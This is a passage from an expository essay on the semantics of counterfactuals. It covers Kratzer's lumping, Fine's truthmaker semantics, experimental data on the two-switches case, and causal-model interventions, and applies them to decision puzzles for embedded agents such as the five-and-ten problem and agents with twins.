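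Kratzer uses parts of worlds to repair a simple theory of counterfactuals. In that theory, we evaluate "if A were true, C would be true" by assuming A and adding true propositions for as long as the set remains consistent. The counterfactual is true if every way of doing this reaches a point where the set implies C. "If A were true, C might be true" is true if at least one way of adding truths never rules C out.

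As it stands, the theory gives absurd results. Suppose Paula is buying a pound of apples and the Atlantic is not drying up. Then "Paula is buying a pound of apples or the Atlantic is drying up" is true, because its first half is. If we now assume that Paula is not buying apples and add this disjunction, it follows that the Atlantic is drying up. So the theory makes it true that if Paula weren't buying apples, the Atlantic might be drying up.

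Kratzer's remedy is a relation called lumping. A proposition p lumps a proposition q in a world if p is true in that world, and q is true in every part of the world where p is true. If Paula painted a still life with apples in it, "Paula painted a still life" lumps "Paula painted apples", because they are not separate facts. Under the new rule, anyone who adds a proposition must also add everything it lumps. No part of the actual world contains the Atlantic drying up, so every part that makes the disjunction true also contains Paula buying apples. The disjunction therefore lumps "Paula is buying a pound of apples". That contradicts the assumption, so we cannot add the disjunction, and the absurd result no longer follows.

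This rule requires partial situations, because if the only part of the actual world were the whole world, every truth would lump every other truth.

The same rule blocks a bad inference in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent takes the $5, "the agent takes the $5 or ends up with nothing" is true. If we kept this disjunction while supposing that the agent takes the $10 instead, we would conclude that the $10 bill is worthless. But the disjunction lumps "the agent takes the $5", so we must drop it. Kratzer treats a non-accidental generalization, such as "whoever takes a bill ends up with its value", as true in every situation of a world or in none. So it lumps no accidental facts, and every other truth lumps it. Keeping "the agent ends up with $5" therefore requires keeping the law, and the two conflict once we suppose that the agent takes the $10. What remains after we drop "the agent ends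 up with $5" implies that the agent would end up with $10.

Much then depends on which generalizations are accidental. In another of Kratzer's examples, King Ludwig of Bavaria is in his castle whenever the flag is up and the lights are on. Today he is away, with the lights on but the flag down. If the flag were up, the king would be in the castle. Lumping rules out keeping the king away and concluding instead that the lights would be off. The generalization and the king's absence together imply that the flag is down or the lights are off. Since the lights are on, this disjunction lumps "the flag is down", which contradicts the supposition that the flag is up.

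If a passer-by hoisted the flag as a prank, that would not bring the king back. Kratzer gets this result by reclassifying the generalization as accidental. It is then true only in situations that contain every occasion when the flag is up, so it lumps the exact number of those occasions, say 115. One more hoisting would contradict that number, so the generalization has to be dropped, and the king would still be away.

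An agent with a twin faces the same question of whether "the twin takes whatever bill I take" is a law or an accidental truth. If it counts as a law, the twin would also have taken the $10 had the agent done so. If it counts as accidental, the twin would still have taken the $5. Lumping does not determine which it is, and Kratzer writes "I wish I knew" about which truths are accidental in general.

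### Why gaps are not enough

Lumping only affects which facts carry over when we suppose something. It cannot help if the supposition is true in no situation at all. Let R be the sentence "the program returns 10", where "the program" means a particular text with a particular input and particular rules for running it, and suppose it in fact returns 5. The argument that no situation makes R true has four premises:

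1. Every situation is part of some possible world.
2. If a sentence is true in a situation, it is true in every world that includes that situation.
3. In every possible world, the program returns 5.
4. In no possible world does the program return both 5 and 10.

Suppose some situation makes R true. By the first premise, it is part of a possible world, and by the second, the program returns 10 in that world. By the third, the program also returns 5 there, which the fourth rules out. So no situation makes R true, however much it leaves open.

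The third premise is compatible with a computer malfunctioning or its owner installing different software, because R is about the text, not the computer. A faulty computer that prints 10 does not make this text return 10, and neither does a computer running another text. Supposing that either of these things happens is different from supposing R.

The second premise is that truth persists. Exact verification does not persist, but the argument still applies to Fine's theory if we restrict it to possible states, because a world makes a sentence true if any part of that world exactly verifies it. Humberstone's possibilities lead to the same conclusion without any mention of worlds. No possibility settles R as true, so every possibility settles it as false, and none leaves it undecided.

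Kratzer's formal definition makes "C would be true" true if every consistent set containing the antecedent and suitable truths is contained in a larger one that implies C. No such set exists when the antecedent is R, because nothing containing R is consistent. The counterfactual is then trivially true for any C, as it is in Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories. The definition also preserves Substitution for false antecedents, because it determines consistency and implication using only worlds.

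### Gaps and contradictions

A situation has a gap if it makes a sentence neither true nor false, and it contains a contradiction if it makes a sentence both. Logicians have studied each separately. In the three-valued logic K3, a sentence can be true, false or neither. "A or not A" can then fail to be true, but a contradiction still implies everything, because A and not-A are never true together. Gaps alone therefore fail the test about logical facts. They would let an agent avoid taking a position on the program's output, but not suppose the wrong output and still draw sensible conclusions. In the logic LP, a sentence can be true, false or both, and a contradiction no longer implies everything, because A and not-A can both be true while some other sentence is not. Jago notes that Fine's states can reproduce either logic under suitable conditions.

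Incompleteness is still useful even if we allow impossible states. The fusion of the three states of the computer is impossible, but none of the three makes "the computer prints 5" true. A contradiction appears only after someone works out what the program does. Because the fusion is incomplete, it can leave out that calculation and everything that would follow from it, such as 5 = 10.

### The cost of each way out

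One solution is to reject the first premise and admit impossible states. Fine's requirement that every fusion exist supplies only some of these states. It supplies one in which the computer contains the program, runs it correctly and prints 10, because each of these things is possible separately. "91 is prime" is not obviously a combination of this kind, so a theorist has to add a state that verifies it. The models Jago describes include such a state because they give every basic sentence at least one verifier, but Champollion points out that other versions allow some sentences to have none.

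Fine's theory of counterfactuals also needs a relation between states that determines what would result from each one. For a possible state, such as a struck match, we can learn a good deal about this relation from the laws of nature, but those laws don't settle whether 91 coins would still make seven rows of thirteen if 91 were prime. The theorist has to decide that too, and two theorists could decide differently without either making a logical mistake.

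It is also unclear what an impossible state is, since it can't be a part of reality. *What the States of Truthmaker Semantics Could Not Be* (2025) examines which entities, if any, could play the role of states. Fine seems untroubled, describing his theory "as a semantics, not as a metaphysics" in a debate published as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality*. Bjerring notes in *On Counterpossibles* that many philosophers have proposed adding impossible worlds to the standard theory instead, so this solution does not depend on incompleteness.

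Another option is to accept all four premises and instead suppose only that the agent's gripper closes on the $10 bill, or that the computer prints 10. Many possible situations make these sentences true, and a small one can leave out the program. But then something outside the situation must have been different. Either the computer malfunctioned or it contained another program, and the situation leaves open which. This matters to an agent with a twin running the same program, because only a change to that program would affect the twin. This option also gives the agent no way to suppose that 91 is prime. For an ordinary physical act, Lewis's total worlds already give a sensible answer, so the only advantage of using a situation is that the agent need not decide whether the laws, the past or the machinery would have been different.

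The remaining option is to treat situations as states of information. Barwise and Perry's infons fit this reading, as does Fine's semantics for intuitionistic logic, whose states, Jago says, can stand for proofs or pieces of information. An agent that has a program's text but hasn't run it is in a state of information that leaves the output open. But this option also falls short if all information is accurate. In Kripke's semantics, a state establishes "not A" if no further information would establish A. If the program returns 5, accurate information will never establish that it returns 10, so the agent's state already establishes that it doesn't return 10, even though it hasn't yet established that it returns 5.

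So the agent needs states that contain mistaken information. These violate the first premise, but only as a database can contain a wrong entry without anything impossible happening in the world. It is hard to decide how much the agent should infer from such an entry. If it draws every logical consequence, it works out that the program returns 5 and again concludes that 5 = 10. If it draws none, it never learns what the $10 bill would be worth. It needs constraints strong enough to get from taking the bill to having $10, but too weak to reproduce the program's calculation. A faster computer might complete that calculation, so the same counterfactual could be useful to one agent and useless to another. Once an agent has proved that it will take the $5, it has to remove some of its information before it can suppose otherwise, and the theory must specify which information to remove.

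This reading also changes the question from what would happen if the agent took the $10 to what the agent could conclude if it learned that it had taken the $10, and the answers may differ. In the cosmic ray case, the agent would again value the $10 bill at $2, because learning that it had taken the bill would be evidence of damage.

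## Kit Fine's counterfactuals without possible worlds

An agent that reasons with partial situations needs a rule for getting from a situation to its consequences. Kit Fine proposed one in 2012. His theory evaluates "if A were true, C would be true" using the exact verifiers of A, the states that make A true and are wholly relevant to it, without ranking worlds. Fine also gave up Substitution, the principle that logically equivalent antecedents can be swapped without changing a counterfactual's truth value, because of a puzzle about falling rocks.

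### The endless row of rocks

Imagine an endless row of standing rocks, numbered from 1. If any rock fell, it would knock over the next one, and so every later rock would fall too. A falling rock has no effect on the rocks before it. Let F1 be the claim that every rock from the first on falls, F2 the claim that every rock from the second on falls, and so on. If F2 were true, the first rock would still be standing, so F2 > not-F1. In the same way, F3 > not-F2, and so on along the row. It also seems obvious that a rock could fall. Fine showed that claims like these conflict with some plausible principles:

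- Entailment: if A entails C, then A > C.
- Substitution: if A and B are logically equivalent and A > C, then B > C.
- Disjunction: if A > C and B > C, then (A or B) > C.
- Infinite Conjunction: if A > C1, A > C2 and so on without end, then A > (C1 and C2 and ...).

Bacon (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, gives a short version of the proof, which applies to the rocks as follows. Let E be the claim that at least one of F1, F2, F3 and so on is true, which means that the rocks all fall from some point on.

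1. F2 > not-F1, because the first rock would still be standing.
2. (not-F1 and (F3 or F4 or ...)) > not-F1, by Entailment.
3. (F2 or (not-F1 and (F3 or F4 or ...))) > not-F1, by Disjunction.
4. E > not-F1, by Substitution.

The last step works because the antecedent in step 3 is logically equivalent to E. Omitting F1 makes no difference, since if all the rocks fall, then all the rocks from the second on fall. The same reasoning gives E > not-F2, E > not-F3 and so on. Infinite Conjunction then combines these results into the conclusion that if the rocks fell from some point on, there would be no point from which they all fell. This contradicts the supposition that a rock falls.

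Lewis's theory avoids this by giving up Infinite Conjunction. A world where the rocks start falling at the thousandth is presumably closer to the actual world than one where they start at the tenth, and there is always a closer one. Each of the counterfactuals E > not-F1, E > not-F2 and so on is then true, but E > (not-F1 and not-F2 and ...) is false. Fine considered another definition that uses worlds, in which A > C is true only if C holds in all the A-worlds in question when there is no closest one. This definition saves Infinite Conjunction but loses Disjunction. According to Embry's critique of Fine, *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, Fine thinks losing either principle is unacceptable. He rejects step 4 instead.

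Bacon describes a similar conflict for a rational agent. Suppose time has no first day, and every day a man may press a button. The first press gives him a chocolate, and every later one a painful zap. A display shows whether he has pressed it before. It seems sensible for him to be disposed to press it if he has never pressed it before. But the same principles imply that he cannot have this disposition every day if he could have declined on every day up to some date. Bacon is not satisfied with Lewis's answer or Fine's, and develops a different logic based on how probable conditionals are.

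In Fine's theory, Substitution also fails in much simpler cases than an endless row of rocks or days. This matters for an agent with a finite memory, which may never have to reason about endless rows and could keep using Substitution if it failed only there.

### Verifiers and outcomes

The theory starts with the exact verifiers and falsifiers of simple sentences. It then uses the following clauses for "not", "and" and "or".

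| Sentence | A state exactly verifies it if the state | A state falsifies it if the state |
|---|---|---|
| not A | falsifies A | exactly verifies A |
| A and B | is the fusion of a verifier of A and a verifier of B | falsifies A, falsifies B, or is the fusion of a falsifier of each |
| A or B | verifies A, verifies B, or is the fusion of a verifier of each | is the fusion of a falsifier of A and a falsifier of B |

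The truth condition for counterfactuals adds a relation between states and worlds. A state u can be a possible outcome of imposing a state t on a world w. Then

A > C is true at w exactly when every possible outcome of imposing any exact verifier of A on w contains an exact verifier of C.

So the counterfactual is true only if C holds in every outcome of every way A could be true. An outcome can contain much more than C needs. If Sue takes her pills, gets better and goes for a walk, the outcome still makes "Sue gets better" true.

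Embry illustrates the failure of Substitution with Sue's pills. "If Sue were to take her pills, she would get better" is true. "Sue takes her pills" is logically equivalent to "Sue takes her pills and the cyanide, or takes her pills and not the cyanide". But the state of Sue taking both the pills and the cyanide is an exact verifier only of the longer sentence, because the cyanide is irrelevant to whether she takes her pills. Imposing that state leads to her death, so the counterfactual is false with the longer sentence as its antecedent.

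Fine's theory also handles a simpler sentence well: "If Sue were to take her pills or the cyanide, she would get better." This sounds false, and it is false on Fine's theory because one way of making the antecedent true, taking the cyanide, would kill her. On Lewis's theory, the sentence is true if the worlds where she takes the pills are closer than the worlds where she takes the cyanide.

The proof about the rocks fails for the same reason as the inference about the pills. The state in which all the rocks fall exactly verifies E, but its outcome does not make not-F1 true. That state does not exactly verify the antecedent in step 3, because the first rock's fall is irrelevant to F2 and the other half of the antecedent requires some rock to be standing. Step 3 can therefore be true when step 4 is false.

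### The two switches

The light with two switches, which is on when both are up or both are down, gives a finite test of Substitution that doesn't depend on poison. Both switches are initially up. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, ran the test online with native speakers of American English. Each participant saw a wiring diagram and judged one of five sentences true, false or indeterminate. Each also judged a false check sentence, "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off". The researchers excluded the 38% of responses that failed this check or other requirements and kept 1,425.

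| Supposition | The light would be | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A was down | off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| Switch B was down | off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| Switch A or switch B was down | off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| Switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| Switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

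The third and fourth sentences have logically equivalent antecedents, yet 69% of people accepted the third and only 22% accepted the fourth. This is probably not because people understood "or" as "one or the other, but not both". When other participants saw a picture with both switches down, 81% judged "Switch A or switch B is down" true and 91% judged "Switch A and switch B are not both up" true, so most people treated the two as equivalent. The gap is also unlikely to arise just because the fourth sentence is harder to process. When the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 95% accepted the sentence with "or" and 85% accepted the one with "not both". The large gap appeared only when lowering both switches would leave the light on.

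These results contradict the theory of closest worlds in another way, however we define closeness. Any closest world where the switches are not both up must be a closest world where A is down or a closest world where B is down. Most people accepted that the light would be off if A was down, and also if B was down. The theory therefore predicts that the light would be off if the switches were not both up, but most people did not accept that.

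Fine's theory rejects Substitution in general, but it does no better here. Let a be the state of switch A being down and b the state of switch B being down, and treat "down" as "not up". By the clause for "or", the exact verifiers of "switch A or switch B is down" are a, b and their fusion. The exact verifiers of "switch A and switch B are not both up" are the falsifiers of "switch A is up and switch B is up", which by the clause for "and" are also a, b and their fusion. Since the two antecedents have the same verifiers, Fine's truth condition must give both counterfactuals the same truth value.

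It makes both false, because imposing the fusion lowers both switches and leaves the light on. Removing fusions from the two clauses would make both true. Neither version matches what people said. Ciardelli and colleagues note that any theory with this equivalence, one of De Morgan's laws, has the same problem. They add that Fine's later semantics for intuitionistic logic distinguishes the two antecedents, though apparently nobody had yet used it for counterfactuals.

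They explain the difference by saying that "switch A or switch B was down" raises two suppositions, which people consider separately, while "not both up" raises only one. They add that people hold fixed whatever a supposition does not call into question. Supposing that A is down leaves B up, so the light goes off. Supposing that the switches are not both up calls both positions into question, so the light could be on or off. The theory treats each supposition as a set of total worlds, so it gives the two sentences different truth values without using partial states.

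Other researchers dispute parts of this explanation. In *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg replicated the main effects in a simpler scenario, but found that they depend on an explicit "not". Their results also suggest that Substitution fails, but are consistent with a theory of minimal change. Romoli and colleagues therefore keep closest worlds and propose that "not", like "or", can introduce several suppositions. In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter describes several wrong predictions of the account that Ciardelli and colleagues prefer. So the case against giving the two sentences the same meaning is stronger than the case against closeness.

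### Too much snow

Fine's requirement that a counterfactual hold for every verifier of its antecedent gives the right answer about the cyanide, but Embry shows that it can be too strict. Suppose someone who stayed home yesterday says, "If it had snowed, I would have gone skiing." This could easily be true. But one way for it to snow is for 100 feet to fall, and then nobody would have gone skiing. The state of 100 feet of snow falling is wholly relevant to whether it snowed, so it is an exact verifier of the antecedent. Fine's theory therefore makes the counterfactual false.

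The same thing happens with "If Sue were to take some of these pills, she would get better", if taking 25 of them would harm her. Embry calls such antecedents determinable, because many different specific states can make them true. Most descriptions of actions are determinable. "The agent invests some money" could mean a dollar or its entire savings, and "the agent takes the $10" covers taking it gently or tearing it in half.

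Fine could require only that some verifier, rather than every verifier, lead to C. Then "If it had snowed, I would have gone skiing" would be true because of eight inches of snow. But "If it had snowed, I would not have gone skiing" would also be true, because of the 100 feet. Together, they would imply that if it had snowed, the speaker would both have gone skiing and not have gone.

Embry's other repair uses closeness to choose among the verifiers. A world with 100 feet of snow is further away than one with eight inches, so we can ignore it. But there may be no closest world where the antecedent is true, as in Lewis's example of the line. If the line is an inch long, Lewis's definition makes it true that if it were longer than an inch, it would not be longer than an inch and a half, or than an inch and a quarter, and so on. Infinite Conjunction would then imply that it would not be longer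 than any length over an inch, which is absurd. Adding Lewis's definition to Fine's theory therefore means giving up Infinite Conjunction.

Under Fine's alternative definition, when no A-world is closest, A > C is true only if C is true in all the A-worlds. Embry repeats Fine's argument that this makes Disjunction fail. Suppose that the worlds w1, w2, w3 and so on get ever closer to the actual world. A is true only in w1 and w2, while B and C are both true in w2 and every later world but not in w1. The closest A-world is w2, where C is true, so A > C is true. There is no closest B-world, but C is true in all the B-worlds, so B > C is true. There is also no closest world where "A or B" is true, and C is false in one such world, w1, so (A or B) > C is false.

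Fine's argument against possible worlds relied on both Disjunction and Infinite Conjunction. Embry argues that if Fine's own theory has to give up one of them to handle the snow example, we might as well keep possible worlds and Substitution. A defender of Fine could instead say that context rules out absurd verifiers, such as 100 feet of snow. That would get the example right, but the theory would then need its own account of which verifiers count, just as possible-worlds theories use closeness to determine which worlds count.

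The problem is less serious for an agent that can describe its options precisely. The strict requirement has little effect when the agent asks what would happen if it invested exactly $100. The requirement is even useful when an agent wants a guarantee. If a plan is to "take one of the bottles on the shelf" and the choice is left to a later step, the agent should want to know that every bottle is safe.

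### What stays fixed

In the snow example, Fine's theory is too strict because the antecedent has too many verifiers. *Change the Subject* (McHugh 2026) describes cases where the theory seems to give two antecedents the same verifiers, though people treat them differently. Suppose that Alice is 25, Bob is 15, and nobody under 21 may enter a bar. "If Alice were younger than Bob, they could both enter the bar" seems false, because we imagine a younger Alice. "If Bob were older than Alice, they could both enter the bar" seems true, because we imagine an older Bob. Yet Alice is younger than Bob exactly when Bob is older than Alice.

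McHugh finds such pairs throughout English. If Socrates resembled the handsome Adonis, both would be handsome, but if Adonis resembled Socrates, neither would be. In each case we tend to imagine the subject of the sentence (which linguists call the figure) changing while the object (the ground) stays fixed. If we suppose instead that "Socrates and Adonis resembled each other", either could change, so we can't tell whether they would be handsome.

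Defenders of possible worlds can reply that "if Alice were younger than Bob" means "if Alice were younger than Bob actually is", in which case the two antecedents are not equivalent. McHugh answers with two points on a line, A at 2 and B at 4. The claim that A would be past 4 if it were to the right of their midpoint has a true reading, on which A moves and the midpoint moves with it. The claim that A would be past 4 if B were to the left of their midpoint does not seem to have one. Yet both antecedents amount to A being to the right of B, since a is greater than (a + b)/2 exactly when a is greater than b. The two claims differ even though neither antecedent refers to the midpoint's actual position.

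Fine's work on relations makes it difficult for him to account for such pairs by giving the two antecedents different verifiers. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kit Fine* explains, he thinks it would be arbitrary to say that Scarlett's love for Rhett consists in her loving him rather than in his being loved by her, and extravagant to accept both. He therefore proposes "neutral" relations that have no direction. McHugh quotes him as holding that block a's being on top of block b is the same state as b's being beneath a. If the state is the same, "if a were on top of b" and "if b were beneath a" have the same verifiers, so Fine's theory makes them interchangeable. But people imagine moving a different block in each case.

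Suppose we treated a's being on b and b's being beneath a as separate states anyway. Whenever one occurred, the other would have to occur too, and the only general explanation available in truthmaker semantics is that one is part of the other. So every state of a's being on b would contain a smaller state of b's being beneath a, which would contain a still smaller state of a's being on b, without end. McHugh considers this a great deal to accept in order to explain a sentence about two blocks.

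McHugh prefers an aboutness theory, in which the topic of a sentence affects what we hold fixed. To evaluate a counterfactual, we choose a time, vary the part of the world the antecedent is about at that time, and run the laws of nature forward from there. We then attach the actual past and keep only the worlds where the antecedent is true. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in those worlds, or in whichever of them the theory selects. By default, a sentence is about its grammatical subject. "Alice is younger than Bob" is about Alice's age, so her age varies and Bob's stays the same.

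The theory needs an addition to handle "or". Suppose that blocks A and B are on separate patches of grass with a path between them. If A were beside B or B were beside A, both would still be on grass. But if A and B were beside each other, they might both be on the path. Both blocks are subjects in both antecedents, so to explain the difference the theory has to treat the two halves of the "or" as separate suppositions. Ciardelli and colleagues already do this, but McHugh points out that their theory cannot explain the difference between Alice and Bob, because it holds the same facts fixed for logically equivalent suppositions.

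McHugh relies on intuitive judgments about these sentences, not a survey. Even if the judgments are right, they matter less to an embedded agent than to a linguist. Suppose the agent plans to take the $10 and expects its twin to take the $5. "If I matched my twin" suggests that both take the $5, while "if my twin matched me" suggests that both take the $10. The agent can avoid the ambiguity by stating which choice it is changing. It still has to work out whether its twin's choice would change as a result, and English grammar provides no evidence about that.

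Like Ciardelli and colleagues' explanation of the switches, the aboutness theory uses total worlds. Both theories improve on Lewis through their choice of what to hold fixed, and neither choice requires an incomplete description of the world.

### Building worlds from transitions

Brast-McKie extends Fine's framework to counterfactuals with tenses and replaces the relation of imposing a state on a world. The theory defines possible worlds using states, their parts, times and a "task" relation, which describes the possible transitions from one state to another. To evaluate a counterfactual, it compares worlds at a single time, ignoring their past and future. The comparison is based on which states are possible and which are parts of others, so the theory does not need a separate relation of similarity. Brast-McKie has implemented the semantics in model-checking software and applies it to counterfactuals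 about the past, including those on which an earlier event would have been different.

This change is useful for an agent that learns, because nobody can observe how similar two worlds are, but an agent can observe that closing its gripper on a bill is followed by holding the bill. It could use many such observations to estimate which transitions are possible. The theory still has to start with the right transitions. If one model allows an agent's program to stay the same while its gripper takes a different bill, and another does not, the two models can lead to different conclusions about what would have happened.

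Ignoring the past when comparing worlds also affects deterministic agents. If the only possible transitions are those that deterministic laws allow, the same past always leads to the same present, so a world in which the agent now acts differently must have had a different past. This sensibly implies that Suzie should lower her hand when she bets on whether the distant past determined that she would. But it is a problem in Gallow's case, where an agent bets on the initial conditions of the universe and should treat them as fixed. Building worlds from states does not by itself reconcile the two cases.

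### What an agent gains

Fine's theory passes the own-action test for physical acts. Even if an agent has proved that it will take the $5, there is a state in which it takes the $10, and the theory can impose that state on the actual world. The agent does not need to give taking the $10 any probability beforehand, so the theory avoids the 0/0 that results from conditioning. Damage from a cosmic ray is not part of the imposed state, because it is irrelevant to which bill the agent takes. As long as the outcome relation does not add the damage, the $10 bill is worth $10. Lewis's theory gives the same answer, so this is no reason for the agent to prefer states to possible worlds.

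For counterfactuals about logical facts, the result depends on which states exist. In the version Embry describes, states have a fusion only if they can occur together. If no state verifies "the program returns 10", every counterfactual with that antecedent is trivially true, as on Lewis's theory. If an impossible state verifies it, the outcome relation has to cover that state too.

In the copies test, Fine's principles for the outcome relation leave open what the twin would do if the agent chose differently. Suppose the agent and its twin both take the $5. In one model, the outcome of imposing the agent's taking the $10 includes the twin still taking the $5, so their choices differ and the agent gets nothing. In another model, the outcome includes the twin taking the $10, and the agent gets $10. Both models can satisfy all of Fine's principles, but "If the agent took the $10, it would get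 $10" is false in the first and true in the second.

Fine intends "possible outcome" to cover more than physical effects. In one of Embry's examples, if Johnny were to have a child, his brother would be an uncle, although the birth would not cause this in the way that one falling rock knocks over the next. Someone could argue that the twin's choice follows from the agent's in a similar way, because both run the same program, or could reply that the agent's gripper might move differently while the program stays the same. Fine's theory is compatible with both views because it treats the outcome relation as primitive, that is, not defined in other terms. The theory specifies which counterfactuals follow from which others, but not which ones are true to begin with.

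The relation also depends on a whole world, and Embry suggests why. "If I had let go, Sue would have fallen" is true only because of features of the actual world, such as gravity. The imposed state can be small, but the theory imposes it on a whole world, so the theory as stated does not pass the size test. An agent could instead use a partial description that covers gravity, the rope and Sue, but it would then need to know what it can leave out. Omitting the weather might be harmless, but omitting a safety net would give the wrong answer. Savage's small worlds raise the same problem, and Fine's theory does not solve it.

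The clearest gain from Fine's theory is in sentences with "or". An agent that accepts "if I took the pills or the cyanide, I would get better" and then chooses at random could kill itself. Fine's theory rejects the sentence because it checks each option separately. The theory of Ciardelli and colleagues can do this too, by assigning a separate set of total worlds to each option. Partial states therefore make it convenient to check the options separately, but they aren't necessary.

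An agent that uses Fine's theory to make choices still needs a source for the outcome relation. A causal model could provide it, since it specifies how some variables respond when others change. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has combined Fine's states with such models.

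## Interventions on a few variables, and agents with copies

A causal model describes part of the world with a few variables and the equations that relate them. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) defines it as a finite set of variables, their actual values, and equations that give the value of a variable in terms of the variables that directly influence it. The definition doesn't allow loops, so no variable influences itself.

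In their example, a captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies. C stands for the signal, X and Y for the two shots and D for the death. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The equations are

X = C, Y = C, D = max(X, Y).

Both soldiers fire if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either fires. In the actual case, all four variables equal 1. The model leaves out the weather, the prisoner's crime and everything else.

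To find out what would have happened if soldier X had not fired, we intervene on X by replacing the equation X = C with X = 0. C is still 1, so Y is 1, D is max(0, 1) = 1, and the prisoner still dies. If we set both X and Y to 0, D is 0, so the prisoner would have lived if neither soldier had fired.

Deleting the equation cuts the shot off from its usual cause, so C keeps its actual value. Somebody who merely learned that X had not fired would conclude that there had probably been no signal. Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, gives an example of a decision-maker misled by this kind of reasoning. A central banker thinks that if the bank cut interest rates, the economy would be in the condition it is usually in when the bank cuts rates, and so expects growth. The banker has mistaken a correlation for an effect of the cut.

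Interventions pass the own-action test for physical acts. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can still set its act to "take the $10", because the calculation doesn't use the probability of the act. In the cosmic ray case, the ray influences both the act and the $8 repair cost. Setting the act removes the ray's influence on the act but leaves the probability of a ray at one in a million. The expected repair cost is therefore $0.000008, and taking the $10 is worth almost exactly $10.

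A causal model can also be small. In the execution example, an intervention can leave each of the four variables alone, set it to 0, or set it to 1. That makes 81 possible interventions, and an agent could store the result of each.

However, the model is incomplete only about what it leaves out. Every variable in the model has a value after every intervention, so for any sentence about those variables, either it or its negation would be true. In this respect, a causal model is more like one of Savage's small worlds than a situation with gaps.

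### Using interventions as states

The standard theory covers only antecedents that set specific variables to specific values. It assigns no truth value to "If at least one of the soldiers had not fired, the prisoner would have lived", because three interventions would make the antecedent true. We could stop X, stop Y or stop both, and the prisoner lives only if we stop both.

*Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs 2012) uses Fine's clauses for exact verifiers to decide which interventions count. Each intervention produces a new model, and these models serve as the states. The model that results from setting X to 0 exactly verifies "X did not fire". We fuse two states by carrying out both interventions, which is possible only if they don't set the same variable to different values. A > C is true if C is true in every model that exactly verifies A. The sentence about the soldiers is false,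 because stopping only one of them does not save the prisoner. "If at least one of the soldiers had not fired, the prisoner would have died" is also false, because stopping both soldiers saves the prisoner.

Fine's theory takes the outcomes of imposing a state as given, but here an agent can calculate them by solving the equations. Rosella and Sprenger extend the method to probabilities. They average C's probability over the verifying models, giving more weight to models closer to the original, rather than requiring C to hold in all of them. This relaxes the requirement that caused trouble with the 100 feet of snow, but it brings back a measure of closeness.

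Substitution fails in Briggs's theory for the same reason as in Fine's. "If X had not fired, the prisoner would have died" is true, since Y would still have fired. "X had not fired" is logically equivalent to "X had not fired and Y had, or neither had fired". But one way to make this longer antecedent true is to stop both soldiers, and then the prisoner lives, so the counterfactual with the longer antecedent is false. Briggs, like Fine, still treats "not both" and "not the one or not the other" as exactly equivalent, so the theory cannot account for the survey about the two switches, in which people judged counterfactuals with those two antecedents differently.

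Modus ponens, the rule that A and "if A, then B" together imply B, also fails in Briggs's theory. Vandenburgh adapts Briggs's counterexample. Suppose a court ordered the execution, the captain signaled because of the order, and both soldiers fired because of the signal. Consider the sentence "If X fired, then if the court had not ordered the execution, the prisoner would have died." To evaluate it, we first set X to 1, which deletes the equation linking X to the signal. We then cancel the court's order. X still fires, because the shot no longer depends on the order, and the prisoner dies. So the sentence is true, and X did fire. Yet "If the court had not ordered the execution, the prisoner would have died" is false, because without the order neither soldier would have fired.

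The rule fails because an intervention changes the model even when it sets a variable to the value it already has. If an agent that is going to take the $5 supposes that it does so, it gets a model in which taking the $5 no longer depends on its program. It still ends up with the same bill, but the change would matter if the agent then asked what would happen if its program were different.

In *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, Stern (2021) argues that one can accept Briggs's verdicts and still explain them in terms of nearest worlds. Stern revises Vann McGee's theory, in which a sentence is true at a world under a set of hypotheses. We keep the hypothesis that X fired while considering what would happen without the court's order, so the nested sentence is true. This doesn't require any other world to be nearer to the actual world than the actual world is to itself.

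Vandenburgh instead defines an intervention as a change to a model's exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. To suppose that A is true, we change as few of these variables as possible and leave every equation in place. If A is already true, we change nothing, so modus ponens holds. Substitution also holds, because the theory treats a sentence as the set of exogenous assignments that make it true. These models are as partial as Briggs's, so incompleteness does not make either rule fail.

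The verdicts now depend on which exogenous variables the model contains. If the court's decision is the only one, X fires only when the captain signals, and "If X had fired, the captain would have signaled" is true. If the model also has a variable for X firing without a signal, however unlikely that is, the sentence can be false. Vandenburgh thinks this explains some real disagreements. Suppose Smith stands on a roof and then steps back from the edge. One friend says that if Smith had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Smith doesn't want to die, so if he had jumped, there would have been a net. The friends have different causal models, and both models omit most details of the situation.

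### Infinitely many ways

Wysocki (2023), in *An event algebra for causal counterfactuals*, points out that Briggs's method does not apply to variables with infinitely many values. The method therefore can't handle "If the Eiffel Tower were any taller than 320 meters, it might collapse," because there are infinitely many heights above 320 meters. Wysocki identifies an event with the set of all the ways it can come about. Each way assigns values to some variables, and different ways can involve different variables. The event algebra gives rules for finding the event that a complex description refers to. For instance, the event of not being taller than 320 meters contains every height up to and including 320 meters.

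The theory then brings about the whole event in one model, instead of using a separate model for each way the event could happen. In the tower example, a new equation allows the height to take any value above 320 meters. When an event involves several variables, such as "at least one soldier does not fire", Wysocki adds a variable that coordinates their values so that only the permitted combinations occur. He calls this a semaphore intervention.

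The equations in these models can allow several values without assigning them probabilities. "The tower might collapse" is true if it collapses in at least one solution. This avoids having to spread probability evenly over an infinite list of possibilities, which is impossible because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. Wysocki acknowledges that no machine could store infinitely many solutions, but a machine could still check whether a given assignment is a solution.

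An agent with a twin could use such an equation to say only that the twin takes one bill or the other. If both get nothing when they choose differently, the agent can conclude that taking the $10 might bring $10 or nothing, and that taking the $5 might bring $5 or nothing. These conclusions are correct, but they leave out that the twin will choose the same bill, which is the fact the agent most needs.

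### Removing information before adding it

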